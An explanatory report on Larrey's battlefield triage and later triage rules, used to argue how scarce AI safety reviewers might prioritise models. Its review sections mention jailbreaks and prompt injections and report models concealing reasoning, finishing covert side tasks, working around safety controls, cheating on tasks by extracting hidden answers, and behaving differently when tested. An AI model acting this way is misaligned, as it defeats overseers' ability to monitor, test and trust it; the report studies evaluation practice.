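# Larrey's battlefield triage as a model for deciding which AI systems get safety review first

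## What triage means and why AI safety review is short of people

An AI safety review is a human-led examination of an AI system for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. The company that built the system usually does most of the work. Outside evaluators, which are government institutes or independent organisations that test models they did not build, do part of the rest. In 2026, models have come in release waves, with several capable models appearing within a few weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. During a wave, the same people are needed for several reviews at once. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger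 can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days with a model where they used to get weeks.

Military surgeons faced a similar shortage two centuries ago. Dominique-Jean Larrey, who served in Napoleon's armies, sorted and treated the wounded during battle, and most scholars credit him with the first formal system of battlefield triage. Triage may also be a sound way to choose which AI systems reviewers examine first, but the choice of triage rule matters. Larrey treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. The rule of first treating urgent cases that treatment is likely to help, and deferring both the slight and the hopeless, came later. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) traces it to John Wilson, a British naval surgeon writing in 1846. Popular accounts tend to confuse the two rules. The newsletter The Fight to Spread Life, for instance,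 derives from Larrey the question of which outcome a rescuer can change, which is much closer to Wilson's rule.

No one appears to have compared Larrey's triage with the review of AI systems. The nearest match is *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark that uses the rules of mass-casualty medicine to test the ethical decisions of AI models. *TRIAGE* puts the model in the role of triage officer, whereas this report applies triage to the AI systems themselves. Without earlier work to rely on, the report has to support the comparison with cases.

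### Triage, rationing and allocation

The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and originally referred to sorting farm produce. Iserson and Moskop reserve the medical term for situations that meet three conditions. Care must be at least modestly scarce. A health worker must assess each patient, usually with a brief examination. That worker must then assign priority using an established plan or set of criteria.

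Allocation is much broader than triage. A host who seats dinner guests allocates chairs, even if there are plenty. Rationing adds scarcity and a method, as when the United States used cards to control sales of gasoline and food during the Second World War, but it does not require anyone to look at the individual case. A government that sets an AI testing institute's yearly budget allocates money. If the institute then gave every new model forty hours of attention, it would be rationing hours. Triage starts only when somebody looks quickly at each model and places it in the queue according to a rule agreed beforehand.

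Of the three conditions, scarcity clearly applies to AI review, though in an awkward form. In an ordinary emergency department, the less ill wait longer, but everyone is eventually treated. A model with a fixed release date leaves the review queue on that date, even if nobody has examined it. Evaluators can still test it afterwards, but by then the public has it.

The second condition is harder. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute explains that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. It identified them partly by the computing power used in training. This method sorts systems by a proxy instead of examining them, and the institute conceded that it could miss other systems that pose risks.

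The institute's pilot scheme for the tests themselves was much closer to triage. It began with light, automated tests that take a few days to run. If these suggested a relevant jump in ability, the institute moved to a standard tier, which included some manual work and lasted one to two weeks. If the findings were serious enough, it then moved to several weeks of full expert testing. The institute called these tiers a work in progress.

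Triage by an established plan requires someone with the authority to apply it. Iserson and Moskop distinguish triage from triage planning, which is drawing up and adopting a scheme beforehand. AI evaluators can do the planning, but developers give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Unlike Larrey's casualties, who had no say in their examination, a developer has a large say in who examines its model and for how long.

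### What a review contains

Developers divide up their reviews differently. Anthropic reports on seven areas for Fable 5.1, from cyberattack skills to the model's own welfare. Four kinds of work matter here: capability tests, red-teaming, tests of safeguards and checks for deception. Each combines automated and expert work, in different proportions.

Capability tests measure how well a model can do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and many of them run automatically. Anthropic gave its new model two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. On a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Once specialists have written such questions and a marking scheme, a computer can run them on every new model cheaply. The scores may not reflect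 what a model can do outside the test, and the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated results alone.

Other capability tests rely almost entirely on human labor. In one exercise for the same system card, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops against an imaginary engineered pathogen. Independent experts then graded the plans to see whether generalists with the model could match specialists. These exercises seem to be growing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the next version's system card, which describes two scenarios with 16 participants each. Graders judged that the work in one of them would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such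 as a search engine, are similarly labor-intensive.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Domain experts may follow a script, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal and see how far they get with the model's help. The AI Security Institute found this more revealing than automated testing, but it took more resources, so its red-teamers covered fewer areas and usually tried each scenario only once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises many campaigns for ending in a terse summary, and says the reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have done without the model.

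Automation can relieve only part of the shortage. Software already attacks models faster and more cheaply than people do, and it finds more weaknesses. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts this for several standard benchmarks, but objects that every benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attacks and settings count. An automated attacker that wins on a benchmark has searched well, but only within those limits. If the system's users, or the harms they will meet, differ from the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind, the result doesn't cover them. Automation therefore spares experts much of the searching, but they still have to decide where to search, which is often the harder job in a new model.

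Safeguard tests check the barriers that keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Some barriers are in the model itself, which has learned to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the conversation and block parts of it. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the refusals, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads. They can replay known attacks automatically, but inventing attacks that the developer has not prepared for still takes skill. Testing each barrier separately also requires special versions of the model with the other barriers switched off, which only the developer can supply.

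Checks for deception are the least settled part of safety review. Testers place a model in situations where it could cheat, mislead a user or get round a restriction, and see what it does. They also measure whether it could hide such conduct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) was among its most capable models at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Much of the testing is automatic, but people still have to interpret the results. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a suite of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how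 METR detected and handled the cheating.

### Why reviewers are scarce

Money alone will not produce more reviewers quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in testing the most advanced models, including knowledge of how such tests go wrong. It also calls for independence, so an evaluator should hold no shares in the company. Few people have that expertise without having worked for a developer, and some of those who have worked for one are presumably not independent.

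The organisations that do qualify are in wide demand. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and is also one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Another is Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is contributing a team of six for four months.

The overlap makes sense because detecting a model that schemes against its developer takes skills that building models does not. Apollo Research argues that an outside body can gather those skills in one place and spread the work over several developers. This is efficient in quiet months, but when several developers release models at around the same time, they want the same specialists in the same fortnight. Developers also use outside assessors to add capacity when testing is most intense, according to the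 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so demand rises when assessors have the least time to spare.

### Expected benefit and two questions of fact

Reviewers who cannot examine everything thoroughly could look first at whatever could do the most damage. They could instead go by the expected benefit of review, which is closer to Wilson's reasoning than to Larrey's. This is the harm a review can be expected to prevent, given the chances that a flaw exists, that the reviewers find it and that somebody acts on what they find. If any of those chances is close to zero, so is the benefit, however dangerous the model. Suppose the maker of a very capable model will release it on Monday whatever the testers report, while the maker of a moderately capable one has promised to fix what they find. Testers who go by severity would start with the very capable model, but those who go by expected benefit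 may well start with the other.

Developers sometimes reason this way already. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. Whether this reasoning is safe depends on whether reviewers can tell from a quick look which system needs scrutiny, and whether scrutiny changes what happens next. The military, software and AI cases can help to answer both questions.

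A quick look may miss some of a model's abilities. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a cleverer tester might have drawn it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

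Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. Even at a rate of one in ten thousand, a tester who reads a thousand ordinary outputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing an example, though a test built to provoke the behaviour would be more likely to find it.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research describes evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt to it, for example by behaving more safely. An alarming result from a quick test is therefore much more informative than a reassuring one. The AI Security Institute left open how often its light tests would pass a model that its deeper tests would have caught, and AI triage needs that figure more than any other.

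People disagree about whether scrutiny changes anything. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting regulation passed. That benefit comes slowly and is hard to credit to any one review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model, the usual kind until recently, come too late for harms that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

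In at least one recent case, a safety review quickly led to a fix. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the surrounding classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the review repaired a second line of defence.

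## Larrey's ambulances and his rule for treating the wounded, 1792 to 1813

In April 1792 Larrey, then in his mid-twenties, joined the French Army of the Rhine at Strasbourg. An "ambulance" at that time was a whole mobile hospital, including its surgeons, assistants, nurses and wagons, as Slawson explains in *The Development of Triage* (2016). It stayed well away from the fighting. Savornin's *Dominique Larrey (1766-1842) Chirurgien en chef de la Grande Armée* (2026) traces this to a July 1788 ordinance of Louis XVI, which required the medical service to keep a league (about four kilometres) from a battle and let it step in only when the battle was over.

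In *Mémoires de chirurgie militaire, et campagnes de D. J. Larrey*, whose first volume appeared in 1812, Larrey describes how the French army collected its wounded. It left them on the field until the fighting stopped, then gathered them in a convenient place to wait for the ambulance. So much baggage stood in the way that the ambulance never arrived in under 24 hours, and it sometimes took 36 or more. Larrey writes that most of the wounded died for lack of help. He was explaining his own invention and gives no count of the deaths, but he says he saw several wounded men die because of the delay at Speyer, a German town that the French took in the autumn of 1792.

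He could not act on the idea until after a fight at Limburg, towards the end of the year. General Houchard's vanguard held the field there against the Prussians but had to withdraw during the night. The ambulances, which Larrey directed, were too far back to reach some of the wounded. Nobody could return for these men, and the enemy captured them. Larrey then proposed an ambulance that could follow every movement of the vanguard, as the mobile artillery did, and the army's commander agreed.

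Larrey first thought of carrying the wounded in baskets on horseback, but this proved useless, and he turned to light carriages on springs. He called the new unit the flying ambulance. Its first test came soon after, in snow-covered mountains near Königstein, where the enemy surrounded Houchard's men. They broke out through a weak point, and the surgeons brought away about thirty wounded after dressing their wounds on the battlefield. Under the old arrangement the army would probably have left these men behind, as it had left the wounded at Limburg.

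### What one division could carry

Larrey organised the developed form of the unit in 1797 for the Army of Italy. It had about 340 people in three divisions, based at Udine, Padua and Milan. *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (Turner and Shah, 2024) puts each division at 113 men, which makes 340 with the surgeon in chief. Each division had 15 surgeons, two of whom also served as pharmacists. A trumpeter carried the surgical instruments and a drummer looked after the dressings. The orderlies wore red woollen sashes that they could use to carry the wounded.

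Each division also had twelve light carriages and four heavy ones, which were ordinary army wagons, presumably for supplies. Eight of the light carriages had two wheels, for flat country, and carried two men each, lying at full length. The other four had four wheels, for mountains, and carried four men each, with their legs slightly crossed. A division could therefore move 8 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 32 men per trip, and the unit's three divisions could move 96. The surgeons at Speyer had gathered 360 wounded in a convent. If all of them had needed to lie down, moving them would have taken one division twelve trips, or all three divisions four.

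These numbers are small for a Napoleonic battle, but the carriages also helped surgeons treat men on the field. Every surgeon had a horse, so a division could split into many small parties, each with a surgeon, a mounted orderly, a carriage and the supplies for first treatment. The floor of the two-wheeled carriage slid out on rollers to become a stretcher, and in bad weather the surgeons could dress wounds on it. In Egypt, where wheels worked poorly in the sand, Larrey gave each division 24 camels with a basket on either side long enough for a man to lie in.

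Turner and Shah place the field hospital that received these casualties three miles behind the lines. If that is right, it was at least as far back as the old regulations had kept the ambulance. But surgeons now went forward, treated the wounded where they lay and had a way of bringing them back.

### The rule and the reason for it

Larrey's rule about whom to treat first comes from the third volume of his *Mémoires*, in a passage on the battle of Jena in October 1806. Iserson and Moskop place it in his memoirs of the Russian campaign, but he wrote it before that campaign, and the 1814 translation they cite ends before the campaign begins.

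What happened at Jena helps explain the rule. Larrey was not at the battle. The commander of the Imperial Guard, Napoleon's elite corps, kept him at Gera, where he operated on casualties from the edges of the fighting. He writes that the major operations generally succeeded because he did them within the first 24 hours. He heard that surgeons at Jena itself had not dressed the gravest wounds until some time after the battle. He suggests that either the ambulances were too far away or soldiers with light wounds, who could still walk, had kept the surgeons busy for the whole first day.

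To address both problems, Larrey proposed that the army place its ambulances as close as possible to the line of battle and set up a central post where the surgeon in chief, or skilled surgeons under his eye, would perform all the difficult operations. He wrote that the dangerously wounded "should receive the first attention, without regard to rank or distinction", in the translation that Iserson and Moskop quote. The others could wait, because the badly mutilated would otherwise die within hours or, at best, by the following day.

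Larrey explains that waiting does the lightly wounded little harm because their lives are not in danger and they can get to a hospital further back by themselves, especially officers, who usually have transport. So his rule depends on comparing what each man loses by waiting, not simply on ranking wounds by severity. Wilson, the British naval surgeon, gave the same reason forty years later for deferring slight wounds.

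The passage does not mention Wilson's other group, the men who will probably die whatever the surgeon does. Larrey writes as though treatment would save the most gravely wounded, but his argument applies only to men whom treatment can save, since a man who will die either way loses nothing by waiting. A surgeon who followed the wording of the rule would treat the worst wound first, even a hopeless one, although by Larrey's reasoning he should pass it by. Larrey did not write about this difference and seems not to have noticed it.

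Larrey also does not explain how to recognise the dangerously wounded. Perhaps he saw no need, because a shattered thigh is obvious to anyone who looks. Dangerous flaws in AI models are seldom so obvious, so reviewers who borrow his rule need another way to find them.

Larrey claims to have always followed this method, but the next page of the *Mémoires* qualifies that. After Jena he reached Naumburg, where wounded men filled several churches, and he would have gone on operating on the worst of them if he had not had to follow the Emperor and the Guard. The Guard had not fought and had no wounded, yet one of the army's best surgeons had to leave a town full of casualties to accompany it. He adds that his colleague Pierre-François Percy had organised the care of the wounded so well that it left nothing to be desired. This praise is hard to reconcile with his complaint about Jena two pages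 earlier and may be mere courtesy.

Rank was not supposed to affect the order in which wounded men were treated, but it greatly affected which men had Larrey as their surgeon. Leggiere, in the encyclopedia entry *Larrey, Dominique-Jean*, concludes that Napoleon gave the Guard the best medical services while the rest of the army suffered. Outside evaluators of AI are in a similar position when developers decide which models they may see. They can apply an impartial rule to those models, but they still can't review the others.

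### What Larrey invented

Popular accounts credit Larrey with more than he wrote. Hektoen International (2019) says he sorted soldiers into three groups, the dangerously, less dangerously and slightly wounded, and dates the first use of modern triage to Jena. In his passage on Jena, Larrey distinguishes only the most dangerously wounded from the rest, and by his own account the surgeons there did the reverse of what he recommended. The Fight to Spread Life goes further, crediting him with something close to Wilson's rule. Slawson is more careful, noting that Larrey's system did not match what people later called triage because his priorities were different.

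The most thorough check is Strządała's *Dominique-Jean Larrey i geneza triage'u* (2026), for which she read all four volumes of the *Mémoires*, published between 1812 and 1817. She found that Larrey never used "triage" as a technical term, so the word is a later label for his work. She still argues that his practice served the main functions of triage, since he treated men on the field, prioritized them by the severity of their injuries and evacuated them quickly.

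Strządała also finds some reasoning about prognosis in the second volume, where Larrey argues for immediate amputation in certain cases. She takes these decisions to rest on the patient's outlook as well as the danger to his life. In her reading, this is the closest Larrey comes to considering treatability, but deciding whether to amputate immediately or later is separate from deciding whom to treat first. She describes no group of casualties whom Larrey set aside as beyond help. She also warns against assuming that the equal treatment he describes always took place.

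Larrey's claim to both the vehicles and the sorting is disputed, and Percy is a rival candidate. *Care and evacuation of wounded soldiers on the battlefield* (Le Nen, 2026) credits Percy with organising access to the wounded at the front. Percy formed a corps of mobile surgeons and nurses, and in 1799 he introduced the würst, a horse-drawn wagon, into the army on the Rhine. The army gave it up around 1810 because it could carry only the lightly wounded.

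Larrey has a better claim than Percy to have introduced the vehicles first. His Italian unit was at work two years before Percy's würst, and he points out that Percy created his ambulances while Larrey was away in Egypt. Larrey printed drawings of both vehicles so that nobody would confuse them. He describes surgeons sitting astride the würst like gunners, with their instruments and dressings on board. It would have brought a surgeon to the wounded quickly, but it was poorly suited to carrying back a man with a broken thigh.

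It is less clear who first proposed sorting the wounded. Strządała reports that Baker, Cazalaà and Carli, in a 2005 article on the two surgeons, credit Percy with first formulating the idea of selecting the wounded by the severity of their injuries, and Larrey with the organisation that made battlefield treatment effective. She cites no text by Percy to support this, so the claim is hard to assess. Larrey's own rule, however, is in print, along with his reasons for it.

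### Arriving earlier and sorting better

According to Turner and Shah, Larrey's flying ambulances at their best cut the delay before treatment from 24 to 36 hours to about one hour. They also report that over 90% of patients died when amputation was delayed by a week or more, compared with fewer than 25% when Larrey amputated swiftly. Dible, in *D. J. Larrey, a Surgeon of the Revolution, Consulate, and Empire*, a paper read in 1958, reports that 90% of Larrey's wounded recovered after the battle of Wagram. At Smolensk in 1812, Larrey amputated eleven men's arms at the shoulder. Nine of the men survived, and the other two died of dysentery.

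Dible's explanation is that a wound stays fairly free of infection for at least six hours, so a surgeon who removes the damaged tissue in that time gives the patient a good chance. Faure, the established French authority, had taught surgeons to delay amputation. As a student in Paris, Larrey had seen his teacher Desault follow this advice and lose several patients to tetanus.

All of this is evidence for operating early, though it may somewhat exaggerate the benefit. A man whose leg was amputated after a week often needed the operation because the wound had gone bad, so he was already in a worse state when the surgeon began. Hygiene also played a part. After the battle of Austerlitz, some ordinary regiments lost more than a quarter of their wounded to typhus and gangrene in crowded hospitals at Brünn. The Guard, whose wounded Larrey kept apart, did much better.

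None of these figures measures the effect of treating the most seriously wounded first. Measuring it would have required comparing surgeons who arrived equally soon but treated their patients in a different order, and apparently nobody did that. The effect must have depended on how soon the surgeon arrived. In an invented example, one surgeon has twenty wounded men to treat, and each treatment takes half an hour. Five of the men will die unless he treats them within six hours of their injury.

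| When he arrives | Order of treatment | Grave cases saved, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | Any | 0 |
| After 1 hour | Random | 2.5 on average |
| After 1 hour | Gravest first | 5 |
| After 1 hour | Lightly wounded first | 0 |

A surgeon who arrives after a day is too late for all five badly wounded men, whatever order he treats the wounded in. One who arrives after an hour can finish ten treatments in time, enough for all five if he treats them first. If the fifteen lightly wounded men get to him first, as apparently happened at Jena, they take up seven and a half hours, and he is again too late for the five.

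Sorting could help only because the ambulances had arrived in time, and bad sorting could undo everything the ambulances had gained. Beyond that, it is impossible to say how much of Larrey's success came from the ambulances and how much from the sorting. The documented part came mostly from arriving earlier and operating quickly.

Several current AI reforms resemble Larrey's flying ambulance more than his triage. Apollo Research, for example, is placing evaluators inside OpenAI, much as Larrey moved surgeons closer to the fighting. A rule for ranking models doesn't get testers in earlier, and it is of little use to those who arrive too late. But testers who get early access and use it on whichever developer asked first may repeat the mistake at Jena.

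### Russia, when casualties outran the ambulances

Larrey was surgeon in chief of the whole army that invaded Russia in 1812. Leggiere counts eleven flying ambulance detachments for the 500,000 men who crossed the frontier, or one for about every 45,000, and calls the number "woefully inadequate". If each had the same carriages as an Italian division, the eleven could have moved 352 men at a time. Strządała, following the fourth volume of the *Mémoires*, says Larrey organised six divisions in Berlin and improved them at Poznań. Six could have moved 192 men at a time, though he may have added others later.

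The shortage was partly a result of Napoleon's policy. He admired Larrey but distrusted doctors in general, and he refused to create a permanent medical corps or to give its officers equal standing with other officers. Leggiere blames this refusal for Larrey's inability to find a full complement of surgeons even in 1806, when there was one detachment for each of the army's six corps.

The march to Moscow showed the limits of Larrey's rule. At Vitebsk he spent four days searching houses for 350 wounded Russians whom their army had abandoned. A rule for deciding whom to treat first would not have helped these men, because nobody had counted them among the patients. At Smolensk he ran out of dressings and used paper from the archives, with parchment for splints.

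Turner and Shah report that Larrey performed over 200 amputations in 24 hours at Borodino, or one about every seven minutes. Such figures need some caution. Napoleon-Empire's *Dominique-Jean Larrey* credits him with 800 operations in three days at the battle of Eylau in 1807, which would be one every five and a half minutes if he worked all 72 hours without sleep. His assistants presumably did some of them. Even so, Dible puts the French casualties at Eylau at 7,000, so most of the wounded must have been treated by other surgeons or not at all.

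Under such pressure the severity-first rule gives less and less guidance. At seven minutes each, a surgeon can complete about fifty amputations in six hours. Suppose a hundred men will die within six hours without one. Larrey's rule puts them all ahead of the lightly wounded but doesn't determine which fifty the surgeon should take. If ten of the fifty he chooses would die even with surgery, he spends more than an hour on them, and ten others he could have saved die. Wilson and the Russian surgeon Nikolai Pirogov each looked for a way to make that choice, and the war surgery manual of 1917 also addressed it.

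By the time of the retreat, the system had largely broken down. The ambulances scattered in the crush at the Berezina crossing. Larrey had got across, but he went back to the left bank to save his cases of surgical instruments and nearly died in the crowd. The soldiers recognised him and passed him to safety, at times over their heads. Without the instruments, he could still have decided whom to treat first, but he could have done little for any of the wounded.

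At Waterloo in 1815, according to Cambridge University Library's *Dominique Jean Larrey*, there were again too few men and ambulances, and many of the wounded waited hours or even days for attention. Larrey had set out to abolish such delays 23 years earlier. The lesson for AI safety review is that a good rule for sorting can make a shortage of reviewers look more manageable than it is.

### The surgical jury of 1813

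In the spring of 1813 Napoleon fought the battles of Lützen and Bautzen with an army full of young conscripts, and an unusual number of them came away with wounds to the hands and fingers. Some officers concluded that these men had injured themselves to escape service, and wanted to make an example of them. According to *The surgeon and the Emperor* (Feinsod, 1998), the accused were about to be executed when Larrey, alone, opposed the Emperor.

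Larrey chaired a surgical jury that examined 2,632 men to separate battle wounds from possible self-mutilation. The jury cleared them, and Savornin writes that Napoleon congratulated Larrey for demonstrating the conscripts' innocence. Marshal Soult, one of Napoleon's senior commanders, hated Larrey for the rest of his life and later refused to have him buried at the Invalides, the military hospital in Paris where Larrey had worked.

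The jury's task differed from triage because its decision was final. A battlefield surgeon can look quickly because he only has to decide who goes first, and he can correct himself if a man who seemed lightly hurt gets worse. If all 2,632 men were innocent and a hasty inspection was right 99 times out of 100, about 26 of them would have been executed for wounds the enemy had given them. Examining only a sample would have been no better, because one conscript's innocence does not establish another's.

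Larrey also did not object to sorting men in large numbers. In the same volume of the *Mémoires*, he reports that medical juries divided 14,084 wounded men into three classes: those fit to serve, those fit only for auxiliary duties, and those whom the army should send home to France. These juries, too, assessed the men before deciding their future.

The officers had used hand wounds as a proxy for self-injury. Such wounds were easy to see and sometimes were self-inflicted, so it was fair to examine a man who had one, but not to shoot him on that evidence alone. AI reviewers also use proxies, such as the computing power that went into a model or its score on a light automated test. These may be good enough to decide which model to examine first, but someone has to examine a model properly before a regulator bans it, punishes its developer or certifies it as safe.

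## Later triage rules and how often they misjudged the wounded

Over the century after Larrey, surgeons choosing among the gravely wounded also came to consider whether an operation was likely to save the man and how long it would take. This saves lives if the surgeon judges correctly, but he has to judge at a glance, and studies of modern disasters show that such quick judgments are often wrong.

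### From Wilson to the war surgery manual of 1917

In 1846, Wilson proposed deferring treatment of probably fatal wounds along with slight ones. Under this treatability rule, the surgeon has to predict the result of treatment as well as judge the danger. His mistakes are hard to discover afterwards, because if he sets aside a man he could have saved, the man's death seems to confirm his prediction.

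During the Crimean War, the Russian surgeon Nikolai Pirogov was surgeon general at Sevastopol, where he and his assistants performed several hundred operations a day. *The Life and Work of Nikolai Ivanovich Pirogov (1810-1881)* (Koutsouflianiotis, Paraskevas and colleagues, 2018) reports that he divided the wounded into four groups, each with its own destination. The hopeless went to the priest and the nurses. Men who needed an operation urgently formed another group, and those who could wait a day or two travelled to a nearby hospital. The slightly wounded walked to hospital, were treated and went back to their units.

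Koutsouflianiotis and colleagues call Pirogov's system the first triage system, although Larrey and Wilson both came earlier. Pirogov seems to have added provision for the hopeless, whom surgeons following Wilson's rule merely deferred. Military doctors now call this group the expectant category, meaning casualties who cannot be saved with the resources at hand and receive only comfort care. Pirogov also concluded that corruption and bad management in the military hospitals, which no order of treatment could make up for, hurt the soldiers more than epidemics or medical mistakes did.

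Different triage rules were in use at the same time during the American Civil War. The poet Walt Whitman, who dressed wounds for the Union army, saw men waiting their turn whatever their condition. Slawson cites a Confederate surgeon, J. J. Chisolm, who wrote that field hospitals took the severely wounded first, as Larrey had wanted. Slawson also quotes a Union surgeon at the First Battle of Bull Run who chose men for removal because it seemed possible to save them, which is Wilson's reasoning.

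William Keen's manual *The Treatment of War Wounds* (1917) added the question of time. Keen imagined a hospital of 300 or 400 beds that suddenly receives 1,000 or more cases. One urgent case may take so long that the surgeon could treat a dozen others, almost as urgent, in the same time. That case may have to wait, he wrote, because "the greatest good of the greatest number must be the rule." This is the benefit-per-hour rule. Keen gave no formula, but his reasoning amounts to this:

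benefit per hour = (chance of survival with treatment − chance without it) ÷ hours of treatment

Under Larrey's rule, surgeons consider only a patient's chance of survival without treatment. Under Wilson's, they compare that with the chance of survival with treatment, and under Keen's, they divide the difference by the time treatment takes. Iserson and Moskop point out that Keen's rule explicitly allows some patients whom surgeons could save to die so that others can live.

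Modern definitions of the expectant category combine Wilson's reasoning with Keen's. The World Medical Association's definition covers people whom doctors cannot save in the circumstances of the time and place, as well as complex surgical cases that would force a doctor to choose between them and other patients. A casualty may therefore be expectant at noon and urgent at three o'clock, when more surgeons have arrived.

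### When benefit meant military strength

Keen judged triage by how many patients it helped, while other planners of the First World War judged it by how many soldiers it returned to duty. Some wanted to treat the lightly wounded first because they could fight again soonest. One medical handbook listed conserving manpower as the first object of triage and the interest of the sick and wounded as the second.

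The best-known case came in 1943, when the first shipment of penicillin reached the American forces in North Africa. There was far too little for everyone who could have used it, so military doctors had to choose between soldiers with infected war wounds and soldiers with gonorrhoea. Gerald Winslow writes in the encyclopedia entry *Triage* that they gave it to the men with gonorrhoea because these men could return to duty most quickly. Britain made a similar decision in favour of bomber crews with venereal disease. German army doctors had followed the same principle in Russia in 1941.

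The decision looks perverse only if benefit means lives or health. The doctors followed Keen's reasoning, but they sought to get the most soldiers fit for duty from a scarce drug, rather than save the most patients in scarce hours. A 1958 NATO handbook set a similar priority, placing the slightly injured who could return to service in the first of its three categories. According to Winslow, fighting strength increasingly became the dominant stated goal of military triage during the twentieth century.

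A rule that calls for the greatest benefit is therefore incomplete unless it defines what counts as a benefit, and to whom. AI review would have the same problem if evaluators came to define "benefit" as helping a developer meet its release date.

### Twelve casualties under four rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A surgical team has six hours, after which it can no longer save any of the gravely wounded. Twelve men are waiting:

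- One man has a wound that is almost certainly fatal. A two-hour operation would give him a 5% chance.
- One man has a complicated abdominal wound. A four-hour operation would give him an 80% chance.
- Six men are bleeding severely. Each needs one hour, which would give him an 80% chance.
- Four men have light wounds that take an hour each. They will live in any case, but treatment now would return them to duty within days.

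The first eight will die without an operation. Treating everyone would take 16 hours.

| Rule | How the team spends its six hours | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Severity first (Larrey) | The near-hopeless man, then the abdominal wound | 0.85 |
| Treatability (Wilson), gravest first | The abdominal wound, then two of the bleeding men | 2.4 |
| Benefit per hour (Keen) | All six bleeding men | 4.8 |
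| Quickest return to duty | The four light wounds, then two of the bleeding men | 1.6 |

Wilson's rule sets no order among the seven treatable men. If the team happened to leave the man with the abdominal wound until last, it would save as many men as under Keen's rule. Keen's rule therefore mainly settles an order that Wilson left open, and under it the man with the abdominal wound loses an 80% chance of survival.

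All these figures assume perfect sorting. Suppose the team cannot tell severe bleeding from a light wound, and under Keen's rule picks six of those ten men at random. On average it will choose 3.6 men who are bleeding severely and save 2.88 of them, instead of 4.8. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, conclude that no rule is best in itself. Deferring hopeless cases or long operations does the most good only if triage officers can recognise which wounds are fatal or will take long to operate on. A surgeon who can judge danger but little else may do better with Larrey's simpler rule.

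### Was early triage egalitarian?

In *Triage and Equality*, Baker and Strosberg (1992) argue that many writers confuse two models of triage when they treat the whole sequence as one effort to save as many lives as possible. In their view, egalitarian triage has been widespread and successful on the battlefield, in emergency rooms and in intensive care. They say utilitarian triage, which aims at the greatest total benefit, has appeared only sporadically and typically collapses under public scrutiny.

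Larrey's insistence on ignoring rank supports them. The surgeon and ethicist Paul Walker accepts their distinction in *Triage in a Pandemic* (2020), and adds that Larrey was reacting to officers whose servants carried them in ahead of poorer soldiers with worse wounds. Walker traces the utilitarian model to the eighteenth-century British hospital doctors John Aitken and Thomas Percival. On this reading, the penicillin decision comes from a different tradition than Larrey's rule.

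The evidence for public disapproval is weaker. Moskop and Iserson cite the ethicist Robert Veatch's prediction that health professionals would prefer saving the most lives and the public would prefer treating the sickest first. Veatch may have been wrong about either group.

The argument has two main problems. First, ignoring rank is compatible with both models, because a utilitarian also counts a private's life as equal to a general's. Larrey defended his rule by comparing what each man would lose by waiting, as a utilitarian could have done. Second, and more seriously, Keen's manual states the utilitarian principle outright, so nobody needed to misread it to find that principle there. Winslow's view that egalitarian and utilitarian reasons were mixed from the beginning fits these texts better.

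Winslow, as well as Baker and Strosberg, have tried to justify triage without appealing to total benefit. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its institutions to benefit its worst-off members as much as possible. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Winslow asks what triage rules people would choose under the same condition. He answers that they would want to reduce their chance of dying, so they would give priority to patients whom doctors can save without using a disproportionate share of resources.

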